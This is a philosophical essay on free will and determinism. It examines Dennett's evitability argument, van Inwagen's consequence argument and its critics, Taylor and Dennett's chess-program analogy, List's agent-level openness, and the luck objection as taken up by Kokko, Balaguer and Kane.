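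Dennett proposed a practical test in *Not All In Our Genes*, an Outlook India essay adapted from the book. A harm is inevitable if we can't take steps to avoid it using information we can get in time. His short sight is genetic, but glasses correct it if he wants to wear them. He couldn't speak Chinese because of his upbringing, but could largely have cured that by moving to China. When he wrote in 2003, however, nothing could prevent Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. Many people at risk chose not to take a test that would have told them with near certainty whether they carried the mutation. Dennett expected the same people to be first in line for the test if a treatment appeared. The disease would then become evitable, and nobody would have to revise their view of determinism.

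An undetermined event can also be inevitable by this test. According to Gonzaga University's notes, Dennett makes this point in the book by saying that you can't dodge an undetermined lightning bolt, an example close to the lightning field. He is right that chance doesn't make harms avoidable, but you can't dodge a determined bolt either if it comes without warning. So the example fits his remark to Reason that evitability is independent of determinism better than it fits the idea, on the same page of the book, that determinism is a friend to those who dislike inevitability.

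### From patterns to agents

All this assumes that something in a deterministic world really responds to danger. Mozes (2010), in *The Dogmatic Determinism of Daniel Dennett*, objects that Dennett never justifies that assumption. Mozes accepts that simple rules can produce patterns that look as if they were avoiding collisions, and he thinks Dennett explains well how solitary agents could evolve into cooperative ones. But he finds no account of how patterns become agents. According to Mozes, Dennett talks only about events and patterns until page 88, where he suddenly considers what a man falling down a lift shaft could do to save himself. Gilman similarly complains in *Daniel Dennett’s Choice* that Dennett's book doesn't explain how squirrels came to avoid things when rocks don't.

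The book contains more than this suggests. In the second chapter, which ends well before page 88, Dennett replaces the designers of Life patterns with evolution, according to Gonzaga University's notes. He describes how genomes came to deal with parasitic genes, and concludes that a process without foresight can invent one with foresight. Brincker quotes a fuller version from later in the book. For roughly a billion years, genes that were useful to simple cells counteracted parasitic genes that merely copied themselves. The mechanisms for silencing these parasitic genes later helped make complex organisms possible, because such organisms have to switch their genes on and off at the right times.

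Brincker also quotes a passage from *Elbow Room* in which Dennett says that interests began when things first took rudimentary steps to defend themselves. The steps that worked got copied, which made those interests more definite. This helps to explain why an eater isn't an agent. An eater repairs itself because a designer picked a shape that does so, and its survival matters only to the designer. A bacterium swims away from a poison because this kept its ancestors alive, so the behaviour serves the bacterium itself.

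This is still only a sketch, and it includes no point where mere movement turns into action. Dennett thought we don't need one. Every mammal has a mammal for a parent, yet there were once no mammals, and we can accept that they emerged gradually without naming the first. That is a good answer to anyone who demands a sharp line, but a less satisfying one to Mozes, because the dispute is over what makes something an agent, and there is no such dispute about mammals.

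Dennett also invited the objection by writing that evolution generates "something that looks for all the world like avoidance". Fodor seized on "looks" in the London Review of Books. But he also asked, mockingly, why nature would produce creatures that only act like agents, when the best way to make one would surely be to make a real agent. Fodor meant this as a problem for Dennett, but it is a fairly good argument against Mozes. An animal that escapes hawks, floods and traps has to detect each danger and respond to it suitably. If animals do this, and some also compare possible acts as choice machines do, it isn't clear what more they would need to really avoid things.

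Mozes answers with agent causation, which he accuses Dennett of using while officially rejecting it. He holds that causes are things rather than events, so a muscle contracts because of the nature of the animal's muscles and nerves. Dennett can accept this much, because it leaves open whether a thing's nature and circumstances allow it to act in only one way. Mozes may also mean that the agent chooses between acts that are all possible, but Dennett doesn't rely on that claim. The falling man may save himself by grabbing a cable even if the past and the laws of nature fixed that he would grab it.

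### How a determined runner avoids the strike

Ada read the timetable at 12:02 and set off at 12:03. The flash at 12:10 comes whatever she does, so at most she avoids being struck by it. Whether she does depends on what she would have done without the timetable. If she had been planning to leave half a minute before the flash, reading the timetable saved her. If she would have left at 12:03 anyway, she was never in danger, and the timetable made no difference this time. She still has the capacity Dennett called evitability, because she would have waited if the timetable had shown a flash at 12:03:30.

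When lightning strikes by chance, it is harder to say who avoided being hit. In the field whose sky has two visible phases, a runner's risk is 17.3 per cent in an active phase and 1.0 per cent in a quiet one. If a thousand runners wait for quiet phases, about 10 are hit, instead of the 173 we'd expect if they had all gone in active ones. Waiting spares roughly 163 people, but there may be no fact about which ones, because nothing settles which runners the lightning would have hit. In a deterministic field there would be such a fact. The two worlds really do differ in this way, but a runner deciding whether to wait doesn't have much reason to care.

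Ben, who ignored the timetable and got hit, is a harder case for Dennett. His injury happened, so incompatibilists call it inevitable, unlike the harm Ada escaped. It was avoidable by Dennett's test, because the information was available in time and Ben's legs worked as well as Ada's. Someone just like him who had glanced at the timetable would have escaped injury. But the past and the laws of nature determined that Ben wouldn't look, and we can't tell whether he could have escaped just from knowing that a slightly different Ben would have.

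## Whether a determined agent could have acted otherwise

If we blame Ben for setting off at 12:09:30, half a minute before the flash, we normally assume that he could have stayed at the edge of the field. The compatibility claim depends largely on whether he could have stayed even if determinism is true. Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known attempt to prove that he couldn't.

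### The consequence argument

In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), van Inwagen imagined a judge who could save a criminal from execution by raising his hand at a certain moment. The judge kept his hand down, and the criminal died. Nobody had tied the judge up, drugged him or put pressure on him, and he had thought it over calmly, so there is no everyday reason to say he couldn't have raised his hand. Ben's case is similar, since his legs worked and nobody pushed him.

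Van Inwagen puts claims about ability in terms of making propositions false. For example, a man who could have reached Chicago by midnight could have "rendered false" the proposition that he didn't. Let P0 be a complete description of the world at some moment before Ben was born, L all the laws of physics together, and P a complete description of the world at 12:09:30. For Ben, the argument runs:

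1. If determinism is true, P0 and L together entail P.
2. If Ben had stayed at 12:09:30, P would be false.
3. If so, then if Ben could have stayed, he could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, and P0 and L entail P, he could have rendered "P0 and L" false.
5. If he could have rendered "P0 and L" false, he could have rendered L false.
6. He couldn't have rendered L false.
7. So if determinism is true, Ben couldn't have stayed.

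Step 1 follows from the definition of determinism. Step 2 is true because P describes everything at that moment, including Ben's first stride. Step 3 adds that if Ben could have stayed, and staying would have made P false, then he could have made P false. Step 4 relies on the principle that anyone who can make a statement false can also make false any statement that implies it. For example, if there is chocolate cake in a tin, there is cake in the tin, so anyone who can make the second statement false by emptying the tin can make the first one false too.

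To support step 5, van Inwagen considers the statement that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and Peter van Inwagen never visits Alaska. He can make it false only by visiting Alaska, because he can't do anything about the Armada. Ben can't do anything about the world before his birth either, so he could make "P0 and L" false only by making L false.

Step 6 depends on what a law is. Suppose nothing ever travels faster than light, but a physicist could build an accelerator that sent protons at twice that speed. She never builds it because it would cost too much. Then the proposition that nothing travels faster than light is true but isn't a law, since she could have made it false. Van Inwagen concludes that if anyone can make a proposition false, even just by raising a hand, that proposition isn't a law of physics.

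### Doubts about the premises

David Lewis replied that the argument equivocates on "render false", much as critics say Dennett does on "random". In the strong sense, Ben can render a law false only if he can do something that would itself break the law or cause something else to break it, as the accelerator would. In the weak sense, he only has to be able to do something such that, if he did it, the law wouldn't have held. Lewis thought that if Ben had stayed, there would have been a very slight departure from the actual laws just beforehand, perhaps in a few of his nerve cells. Step 6 is therefore false in the weak sense. In the strong sense, step 6 is true but step 5 is false, because staying at the edge of a field doesn't break any law.

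This is a serious reply, since nobody thinks Ben would have needed to perform a miracle to stand still. But it implies that he was able to do something he would have done only if the laws had been slightly different. Incompatibilists think this is a good description of someone who was unable to do it. Gary Drescher's position has a similar drawback, except that the remote past would have had to be different instead of the laws.

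A later version of the argument avoids the phrase "render false". It writes N*p* for "*p* is true, and nobody has ever had any choice about whether *p*". Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, gives its two rules:

- Alpha: if *p* is logically necessary, then N*p*.
- Beta: if N*p*, and N(if *p* then *q*), then N*q*.

If determinism is true, it is logically necessary that if P0 holds, then P holds if L does. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about that. Nobody has a choice about P0 either, so by Beta, nobody has a choice about whether P holds if L does. Nobody has a choice about L, so a second use of Beta gives NP: nobody has a choice about P. So Ben had no choice about anything at 12:09:30, including his first stride.

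Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Alpha and Beta in 1996. Suppose a fair coin lies in a drawer and nobody tosses it. It doesn't land heads, and nobody has a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that nobody has a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, but anyone could have changed that by tossing it.

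The usual repair is to define "no choice" more strictly, so that we have no choice about something only if nothing we can do *might* make it false. Tossing the coin might make it land heads, so on this definition we do have a choice about its not landing heads, and the counterexample fails. *How to Make Beta Better* argues that van Inwagen's own revised version is logically valid. If so, compatibilists have to reject a premise instead of a rule, and say, as Lewis and Drescher do, that in some sense we have a choice about the remote past or the laws.

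Following G. E. Moore, other compatibilists hold that "Ben could have stayed" means "Ben would have stayed if he had chosen to". This can be true in a deterministic world, because it concerns only what would have followed from a different choice.

Van Inwagen answered by applying this definition to step 6. If Ben had chosen to render the laws of physics false, he surely would not have succeeded, so step 6 is still true. If the definition did make one of the premises false, van Inwagen would conclude that the definition was wrong, since he has argued for each premise separately.

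Roderick Chisholm objected more directly. Suppose Cara is standing next to Ben and panics at the thought of being left behind. Moore's definition implies that she can stay, because she would if she chose to. But it seems that she can't, because her panic prevents her from choosing to. Bruce Aune replied in 1967 that this begs the question, because anyone who accepts the definition will deny that Cara can be as described. Keith Lehrer answered that failing to choose something might affect our powers in almost any way we can imagine, so the case is at least logically possible. Cara's case does seem possible, and most compatibilists now look for something better than Moore's definition.

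### Dennett's first answer: it doesn't matter

In *Elbow Room*, Dennett argued that responsibility doesn't depend on whether a person could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. On this view, it doesn't matter if the consequence argument shows that nobody could, and Dennett didn't look for a faulty premise in it.

Dennett argued, partly from the example of Martin Luther, that people can be responsible for an act even if they couldn't have done otherwise. When Luther defended his writings against the Church, he is supposed to have said, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Dennett pointed out that Luther was taking full responsibility, not making an excuse, when he said his conscience left him no alternative. Dennett also said that he himself couldn't torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars, because he saw so clearly that it would be wrong, and that this hardly made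 him less responsible for refusing.

Dennett also thought that nobody could ever find out whether a person would have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. The whole state of a brain and its surroundings never recurs, and even if it did, we couldn't check every atom to confirm it. Yet we hold people responsible every day without knowing this. If responsibility depended on the answer, we would never know whether anyone was responsible.

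Besides, he argued, the answer would be useless. When something goes wrong, we want to know whether it will happen again and what would prevent it. If Ben is careless in general, his friends should remind him to look at timetables. If he missed this one because a wasp had just stung him, they don't need to. Neither conclusion depends on what Ben would do if everything happened again with every atom in the same place.

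The examples of Luther and the torturer are persuasive, but van Inwagen's paper contains a partial answer to them. He thinks we can hold someone responsible for an act he couldn't avoid if we also hold him responsible for being unable to avoid it. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have stayed sober. Luther may likewise have formed his conscience through earlier choices he could have made differently. This answer doesn't help if determinism is true, because the consequence argument applies to those earlier choices too. So Luther's case doesn't show that responsibility could survive if nobody had ever been able to do otherwise.

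It also matters that Luther and Dennett are describing acts they thought right. We admire a person who can't bring himself to torture anyone, but we are much more inclined to excuse Cara for leaving when she couldn't bring herself to stay.

Dennett's last reason is about preventing harm, whereas many people want to know what Ben deserves. P. F. Strawson, in his lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), described the same disagreement between "optimists" and "pessimists" about determinism. The optimist justifies blame by its useful effects on behaviour. The pessimist replies that this isn't "the right sort of basis" for blame as we understand it. Reminding Ben about timetables may be useful even if he doesn't deserve any blame. Dennett can say that desert is nothing more than a practice of blaming people like Ben, but he needs an argument for that beyond the fact that brain states never recur.

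### Dennett's second answer: nearby circumstances

In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), a revision of their 2002 paper, Taylor and Dennett argue that people in a deterministic world often *could* have done otherwise. They think incompatibilism rests on two confused ideas: that nobody in a deterministic universe can truthfully say "I could have done otherwise", and that nobody there can really deserve credit or blame for causing anything.

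They first define a possible world, in simplified form, as a function that gives every point in space, at every time, the value 1 if there is matter there and 0 if there isn't. Suppose a tiny universe has only three places and two times. It has six place-and-time pairs, so there are 2^6, or 64, possible worlds. If its only law is that everything stays where it is, the second moment has to match the first, so only eight worlds obey the law. This law is deterministic, so fixing the first moment leaves only one of the eight.

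Something is then possible if it happens in at least one world in some set, which Taylor and Dennett call X. The broad and narrow senses of "possible" correspond to larger and smaller choices of X. In the tiny universe, if X contains only worlds that obey the law and begin exactly as the actual one does, only what actually happens is possible. If X also contains the law-abiding worlds whose starting state differs in one place, it has four worlds, and other things become possible.

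Their main example comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who imagined missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. Austin insisted he meant that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try. This seems to require the narrowest possible X, and if determinism is true, Austin misses in every world in X.

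Taylor and Dennett reply that X has to be fairly small, but not as small as that. If it includes worlds in which a hopeless golfer has had years of lessons, we will have to say that he could have holed the putt, which isn't what anybody would mean. But they see "no good reason" to admit only worlds identical to ours in the moments before the putt. Austin himself wrote that "further experiments" might confirm his belief that he could have holed it. The blog post *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010) explains their point that any further putts will take place in slightly different conditions, so they would be irrelevant if Austin meant conditions exactly as they were.

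That last step is too quick, because further putts could be evidence about the original one without being what "could have" means. Suppose Austin holes 95 of the next 100 similar putts. Perhaps each putt had a 0.95 chance of going in, in which case he could have holed the first one in exactly the conditions he faced. Or perhaps tiny differences in his grip and the grass determined every result, in which case he couldn't have. We can't tell which from the experiments. They do show that Austin is good at short putts, and Taylor and Dennett can fairly say that this is what he would want to know before the next one.

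### The chess programs

Taylor and Dennett develop the idea with chess-playing computers. In a passage quoted by Information Philosopher, they call computers "marvels of determinism". A program may use pseudo-random numbers to choose between moves, and so play a varied series of games. If we restart the computer in the same state, it will play exactly the same series, but we can still learn from the variety of those games what the program is able to do.

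Suppose two such programs reach the same position, and each loses because it moves a pawn when castling would have saved the game. Program A knows how to castle and often does. Program B's programmer forgot to include castling. We can test them in two ways:

| Test | A castles | B castles |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the position 1,000 times with the same seed | 0 times | 0 times |
| Play the position 1,000 times with different seeds | 430 times | 0 times |

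The first test doesn't distinguish between the programs, although they plainly differ in ability. The second does, and B's programmer would learn from it that something needs fixing. We would naturally say that A could have castled and B couldn't, even though A was always going to move the pawn.

Dennett repeated the point years later in reply to Sam Harris. Miessler's *Daniel Dennett is Wrong About Free Will* quotes him as saying that "you can't assess any ability by 'replaying the tape.'" A car going 60 miles an hour may be able to go 80, but it won't go 80 if everything, including the driver's foot, stays the same. If only exact replays counted, we would have to conclude that the car can't go 80.

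We can apply the second test to Ben and Cara. Imagine a thousand situations that each differ slightly from the actual one, perhaps because a dog barks, a cloud passes or the timetable hangs a little lower. Suppose Ben notices the timetable in 300 of them and stays, while Cara panics and runs in all of them. This real difference between them fits our inclination to blame Ben more than Cara. The test also improves on Moore's definition, under which Cara could have stayed.

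But Ben can object that he wasn't in any of those 300 situations. In his own, no dog barked. A car needs a driver to press the accelerator, so it's fair to ask what the car would do if the driver pressed harder. Ben has no driver, and the incompatibilist wants to know whether Ben himself could have acted differently. As Helen Steward says of the broad sense of "inevitable", facts about slightly different cases may not help a person who is asking about his own.

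The second test also needs a rule about what we may vary. A small change in the wiring of Cara's brain might have prevented her panic. If we allow that change, we have to say that she could have stayed. If we forbid changes to people's mental states, Ben's inattention stays fixed too, and he may run in all thousand situations. Taylor and Dennett would probably let attention vary and keep longer-lasting abilities fixed. That is sensible and close to how we ordinarily judge people, but we can't use the chess programs to decide where to draw the line, because with them we already know which part is the seed and which part is the program.

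### Causes and powers

Taylor and Dennett have a stronger answer to the second confused idea, that nobody in a deterministic world can deserve credit or blame for causing anything. They distinguish between sufficient and necessary conditions for an event. When Betty trips Arthur and he falls, we call her act the cause mainly because he wouldn't have fallen otherwise. If determinism is true, the state of the universe just after the Big Bang was sufficient for John F. Kennedy's death. But a slightly different early universe could have led to the same death, whereas without Lee Harvey Oswald's shot, Kennedy would presumably have lived. So it makes sense to say that Oswald, rather than the Big Bang, killed him.

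Similarly, setting off at 12:09:30 caused Ben's injury, whatever the world was like in 1900. An incompatibilist can agree with all of this. A falling roof tile can also cause an injury, but that doesn't show that the tile could have stayed on the roof.

In an appendix, Taylor and Dennett used their account of causes to attack the consequence argument. Gustafsson (2020) reprints the attack in *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument*. As Taylor and Dennett state it, the argument needs the rule that a person who has the power to cause one thing also has the power to cause anything that thing entails. This rule fails on their definition, which says that a person has the power to cause something if, in some nearby world, it happens along with a certain act of hers, and in worlds similar to that one it never happens without the act.

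An example shows why they are right about the rule. If Ada whistles, it follows logically that two and two make four, because that follows from anything. Ada has the power to whistle, but she has no power to cause two and two to make four, since they would have made four even if she had kept quiet.

Gustafsson answers that the consequence argument can instead use a weaker rule, about what would be true if a person used a power she has. If Ada can do something such that a statement would then be true, she can also do something such that whatever the statement entails would be true. This is hard to deny, and it doesn't imply that she can cause arithmetical truths. It follows that if Ben could have stayed, he could have done something such that either P0 or L would have been false.

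Gustafsson then adds two premises. Nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the remote past *might* have been different, and nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the laws *would* have been different. Together they imply that Ben couldn't have stayed, even if we accept Taylor and Dennett's account of powers.

The appendix refutes one way of stating the argument, but not the best way. Lewis rejects the second premise, since he thinks that Ben could have done something such that L would have been false, without having any control over the laws. A compatibilist would do better to defend that view than to rely on the faulty rule. In *Lovers of the Consequence argument*, Taylor and Dennett announced a rebuttal of Gustafsson and said that the journal *Analysis* wouldn't consider it because they couldn't reasonably be made anonymous.

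Dennett also compared the consequence argument with the bad argument that there can't have been any mammals, because each would need a mammal for a mother. Gustafsson (2023) denies that the two arguments share a mistake. This seems right. The consequence argument needs only one moment before Ben's birth, so it doesn't matter how gradually he later became an agent.

### Fischer and the burden of proof

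In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett wrote that many philosophers have assumed "without specific argument" that we should ask what could happen in exactly the same circumstances. He said that serious investigators of possibility never do this, and that anyone who disagrees must explain why "real" possibility requires considering such a narrow range of circumstances, or why we should be interested in that kind of possibility.

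John Martin Fischer responded to the challenge in his 2003 review. He agrees that scientists are usually interested in broader kinds of possibility, since they don't know every detail of the past and so sensibly ask what the laws of nature allow in general. But he doesn't think this makes the narrow kind unimportant to our freedom, because we picture the paths open to us as continuing the actual past under the actual laws. He calls the idea that we can write the laws of nature "somewhat bizarre". He also points out that the worry behind the consequence argument goes back to Origen, a third-century Christian theologian, and he thinks compatibilists won't make progress by abruptly dismissing a concern with such a long history.

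Dennett replied in *Natural Freedom* that he and Taylor "choose to sidestep it instead of disposing of it", and asked where the burden of proof lies. The appendix goes further and claims to show that van Inwagen's argument fails. According to Gustafsson, though, Dennett still defended the appendix in the same reply, at least for the ordinary sense of causation that he thought we should care about. He also said he was willing to dismiss such an entertaining argument in an appendix.

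The two positions are compatible. Dennett thinks the consequence argument fails if "power" has its ordinary sense. If a philosopher defines a special sense in which the argument succeeds, Dennett doesn't think we need that kind of power. But his reply then depends mostly on the first answer, because Gustafsson's version of the argument doesn't rely on any special sense of "power".

Van Inwagen does offer a specific argument, so the complaint that philosophers offer none is unfair to him. He starts from claims about the Armada and the speed of light that most people would accept, and concludes that nobody in a deterministic world can do otherwise. He leaves "can" undefined, so he doesn't define it as what is possible given exactly the same past. Anyone who rejects the conclusion ought to say which step is wrong.

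Determinism could still rule out acting otherwise even if investigators never ask about exact replays. Van Inwagen considers a philosopher who argues that determinism can't conflict with the ability to do otherwise because our everyday tests for that ability don't involve determinism. He responds with the example of a doctrine on which God foresees every act and no foreseen act is free. Our everyday tests don't involve God's foresight either, but the doctrine obviously conflicts with free will.

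Fischer, on the other hand, thinks that responsibility depends on being sensitive to reasons, so he doesn't require Ben to have the narrow kind of alternative to be responsible. If Fischer is right, the incompatibilist could be right that Ben couldn't have stayed and still be wrong to deny that we may blame him.

### Alternatives at the level of agents

More recently, the philosopher Christian List argued in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019) that the future can be open at the level of agents even if physics is deterministic. If he is right, Ben could have real alternatives with the same state of mind. List calls his view "compatibilist libertarianism" because he accepts the libertarian's demand for real alternatives but denies that it conflicts with physical determinism.

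The same process can be deterministic when we describe it exactly and indeterministic when we describe it more coarsely. The doubling map, for example, has a deterministic rule, but suppose we describe each number only as "low" if it is below a half and "high" otherwise. Starting from 0.1, we get 0.2 and then 0.4, which we describe as low, low, low. Starting from 0.15, we get 0.3 and then 0.6, which we describe as low, low, high. So either "low" or "high" can follow "low, low".

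List thinks people are like this. Descriptions of agents mention beliefs, desires and intentions, and many arrangements of atoms can fit the same description. At 12:09, Ben is impatient, knows there is a timetable and hasn't looked at it. Perhaps some of the physical states that fit this description lead him to set off half a minute later, and others lead him to stay. If so, everything true of Ben as an agent up to that point leaves both acts open. List argues that the level of agents is the right one for asking what Ben can do, because physics has no concept of choosing. For Ben to have free will, List also requires that he is an agent with goals and that his intentions control what he does, so a number in the doubling map doesn't have free will.

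List's approach has an advantage over Taylor and Dennett's, which lets Ben's circumstances differ a little, perhaps including what he was attending to. List holds the whole history of Ben's mind fixed and still finds two ways it could continue. He thinks this openness is real and doesn't merely reflect our ignorance. A gas has a temperature even though temperature leaves out what each molecule is doing, and List thinks facts about agents are just as real.

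Critics object that Dennett doesn't address the traditional problem. Ben has a body as well as beliefs and desires, and at 12:09 that body is in one particular physical state. If determinism is true, that state and its surroundings cause him to set off. The continuation in which he stays begins from a different physical state, so it has a different physical past, all the way back to before he was born. Fischer's complaint about "multiple pasts" therefore applies here as much as it does to Drescher's view.

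The consequence argument can also run from the physical level to the level of agents. The remote physical past and the laws entail the physical state of the world at 12:09:30, and that state settles what Ben is doing as an agent. If nobody has any choice about the remote past, the laws or the way physical states settle what agents do, Beta implies that Ben has no choice about setting off. List has denied that the argument can be stated in his framework, but a small extension of the framework allows a valid version. He can still insist that "choice" makes sense only at the level of agents. But Ben's stride happens at both levels, and it would be surprising if facts that settle whether his leg moves were irrelevant to whether he could have kept it still.

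List's view also depends on facts about psychology. If a complete description of Ben's mind were enough to predict that he would go, he would have no alternative at the level of agents either. In the hidden lightning field, the average rate leaves open whether a strike comes in the next minute, but adding the seed to the description settles it. List has to show that beliefs, desires and intentions are the right place to stop describing Ben, and not just a convenient one.

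*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) criticises List, as well as Scott Sehon and Ned Markosian, who defend compatibilism in other ways. Sehon thinks we explain actions by their purposes rather than their causes, so causal determinism doesn't compete with the explanation that Ben ran to get across. Markosian thinks a person can herself cause an act even if earlier events also caused it. Both views might help to show that Ben's run was really his own, but neither implies that he could have done something else given exactly the same physical past.

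No compatibilist proposal lets Ben's entire past leave both acts open, because determinism rules that out by definition. Dennett can say that Ben had the ability to stay, and List can say that Ben's state of mind left him free to stay. Those are real differences between Ben and Cara, or between Ben and a falling tile. A critic who wants Ben's entire past to leave both acts open is asking for an indeterministic world, and has to explain why Ben would be any freer there.

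## Whether chance in a decision reduces freedom

In Dennett's lightning field example, chance affects only the weather. He objects to random strikes because they would spoil the runner's forecasts. But the enhancement claim compares whole worlds, and an indeterministic world might also have chance inside the runner. Libertarians think that a free decision needs some indeterminism. According to an old compatibilist argument, chance in a decision can only do harm. If that is right, it supports the enhancement claim much better than the lightning example does.

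### Hume and Hobart

Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), argued that we all rely on people to act regularly from their motives. A prisoner planning his escape would rather work on the stone and iron of his cell than try to persuade a stubborn gaoler. A man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon might as well expect it to fly away like a feather as to find it there an hour later. When a kind person gives a peevish answer, we suspect a cause such as toothache. Hume thought morality depends on this regularity too, because we couldn't judge people by their characters if character had no steady influence on their actions.

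In *The same subject continu'd*, a section of his earlier *Treatise*, Hume complained that few people can distinguish two kinds of liberty. A person has liberty of spontaneity if nobody forces her to act. Liberty of indifference would be freedom from necessity, and Hume thought such freedom was only chance.

These examples support a weaker claim than determinism. Hume used "necessity" to mean only that similar events regularly go together and that we infer one from the other. If the gaoler had a one-in-a-million chance of opening the door, the prisoner would still be right to work on the wall instead. Hume believed that apparent exceptions have hidden causes, like a grain of dust that stops a clock, but the prisoner doesn't need to believe this.

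Hobart (1934), in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, applied the argument to single decisions. (Hobart was the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller.) When we reproach ourselves by saying "How thoughtless!" or "How selfish!", we attribute a bad character to ourselves at the time of the act, which makes sense only if the act came from that character. Libertarians want the act to come from the self without being determined by the self's character and motives, which Hobart thought was impossible. So far as an act of will is undetermined, he wrote, it is as if "a freakish demon" had put it into the person's mind, or as if his legs had suddenly carried him somewhere he didn't prefer to go.

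A libertarian might reply that a deeper self chooses among the motives. Hobart answered with a story about a German pastor who explained to his villagers how a steam locomotive worked, after which they asked whether there was a horse inside. The deeper self is like the horse, because we can ask again whether the self chose what it preferred or its choice came from nothing.

Hobart left open whether determinism is true. He allowed that there might be slight "undetermined swervings" in our decisions, but said that each would be a "sheer loss" of freedom. That makes freedom a matter of degree and comes close to the enhancement claim, but Hobart's argument concerns only chance in acts of will. By this argument, no amount of chance in the weather, or even in how people's characters form, would reduce their freedom, as long as their characters then determined what they decided.

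The comparison with the demon also goes too far. Suppose Ada wants to stay at the edge of the field and has a 0.95 chance of deciding to. If she stays, it would be odd to say her decision came from nowhere, since her wish made it very likely. Smoking can cause a person's cancer without having made it certain, and a decision can likewise have causes in the agent that don't determine it. Later versions of the argument allow for this and are instead about what makes the difference between one decision and another.

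### The luck objection

Suppose determinism is false, and that at 12:09:30 Ben has a 0.7 chance of running and a 0.3 chance of staying. In fact, he runs. The luck objection, which philosophers also call the *Mind* argument after the journal that published Hobart's paper, goes like this:

1. If Ben's choice is undetermined, there is a possible world with the same laws and the same past, right up to the choice, in which he stays.
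2. So Ben's character, reasons and deliberation before the choice are the same in both worlds.
3. So nothing about Ben before the choice explains why he runs in one world and stays in the other.
4. If nothing about him explains the difference, the difference is a matter of luck for him.
5. People don't control what is a matter of luck for them.
6. So Ben doesn't control whether he runs or stays.

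The first three steps follow from the meaning of "undetermined". A libertarian has to reject step 4 or step 5, and can point out that we have an explanation of what Ben did. He ran because he was impatient, and if he had stayed, his caution would have explained that. We lack only an explanation of why he ran *rather than* stayed, and the dispute is about whether control requires one.

Kokko (2025), in *The Paradox of Freedom*, argues that chance in a decision reduces one important kind of control, which he calls concrete control. A person has concrete control when her choices follow reliably from her own motives. If her choice between two options is undetermined, she may take the worse one even though she has more reason to take the better one, so she can't count on choosing well. Kokko adds that every reason given for wanting indeterminism in our choices comes down to the intuition that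 free will requires it. He needs this claim because chance might otherwise bring some benefit that made up for the lost control.

Kokko's argument is about decisions as psychology describes them. Chance among the atoms in Ben's brain doesn't reduce his control if it never affects what he decides. But if Ben's state of mind leaves his decision open, he lacks concrete control even if his atoms are deterministic. Kokko therefore directs the argument at Christian List too, although List accepts that physics may be deterministic. He also directs it at Roderick Chisholm's idea that free acts are caused by the agent rather than by any event. Calling Ben the cause of his run may make it his in some sense, but it doesn't help him rely on himself to stay.

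This is a good argument against the view that chance makes Ben freer, but a much weaker one for the enhancement claim. Suppose staying is the better choice by Ben's own standards, and let *p* be the chance that he stays. If his choice is undetermined, *p* is somewhere between 0 and 1, and if it is determined, *p* is either 0 or 1. A Ben who is certain to choose badly is worse off than one with a 0.3 chance of choosing well. Kokko agrees, but notes that it would be better still to be determined to choose well. That's true, but determinism doesn't imply that people are determined to choose well.

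If a thousand people like Ben each have a 0.3 chance of staying, about 300 will stay. Hidden causes, such as how well each of them slept, could instead determine every choice, and 300 could still stay. Determinism would then make no difference to how many choose well. The enhancement claim follows from the luck objection only if we also assume that more people would act on their best reasons without chance.

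### Undetermined but not random

The luck objection is weakest when neither option is better by the agent's standards. In *Libertarianism*, Balaguer (2023) calls people free in the libertarian sense if they make at least some decisions that are undetermined and "appropriately non-random", which roughly means that the agent is in charge of them. The indeterminacy must also help make the decisions non-random. Otherwise, a person would qualify even if her desires made each of her choices 0.9999999 probable, though the remaining chance would not put her any more in charge of them.

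Balaguer concentrates on what he calls torn decisions, in which a person has reasons for several options, can't tell which is best, and decides while still feeling torn. Suppose Ralph is torn between chocolate pie and apple pie, and orders the chocolate. Suppose also that, given the whole state of the world and the laws of nature, each choice had a probability of about a half, and that nothing outside Ralph's conscious reasons and thought significantly influenced which pie he picked.

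According to Balaguer, Ralph controls this choice because he made it consciously and on purpose and nothing made him do it. His conscious choice itself settled which pie he would have. If an unconscious compulsion had settled it, he would have lost control. On his view, the right kind of chance protects Ralph's control by guaranteeing that this didn't happen.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom objects that this kind of control is too weak. Nothing caused Ralph to choose chocolate rather than apple, so it seems Ralph didn't cause it either. Balaguer replies that there may be several kinds of control, and that the one Ralph has is worth wanting even if another kind requires more.

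The example avoids Kokko's main worry, since Ralph can't end up with the worse pie if he considers neither worse. But it isn't clear how much freedom he gains from chance. Suppose a liking for chocolate too slight for him to notice had decided the choice instead. Balaguer would have to treat this as an outside influence, but it seems natural to call it Ralph's own taste. If he is about equally free either way, his case is a counterexample to the claim that chance in a decision always reduces freedom, but it doesn't show that chance ever increases it.

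Balaguer also does not claim to know that we have this freedom. Whether any of our torn decisions are undetermined is a question for science, and he thinks neither our intuitions nor our moral beliefs give us good reason to believe that any are.

### Self-forming actions

Robert Kane thinks chance matters for more than trivial choices, such as which pie to eat. He accepts that many free acts follow from a person's character, but thinks people can be ultimately responsible for those acts only if they helped to form their character through choices that nothing determined. He calls these choices self-forming actions.

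In Kokko's account of one of Kane's examples, an ambitious woman has to decide whether to stop and help someone or hurry on to a meeting. She has strong motives for both and tries to do each. Kane suggests that such a conflict might put her brain into an indeterministic state. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

Kane also argues that chance doesn't always remove responsibility. An assassin who might miss because of an undetermined twitch in his arm is still responsible for the death if he hits his target. This is surely right, but the assassin was trying to do only one thing, while the woman was trying to do two incompatible things. Kokko asks why the effort that happens to succeed should be any more her own than the one that fails.

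Kane answers that the woman treats the choice as an experiment, in which she tries one path her life could take and accepts responsibility for it however it turns out. Kokko objects that this describes a person who has decided to pick at random. The woman hasn't decided that, and she is struggling because she cares which option she takes.

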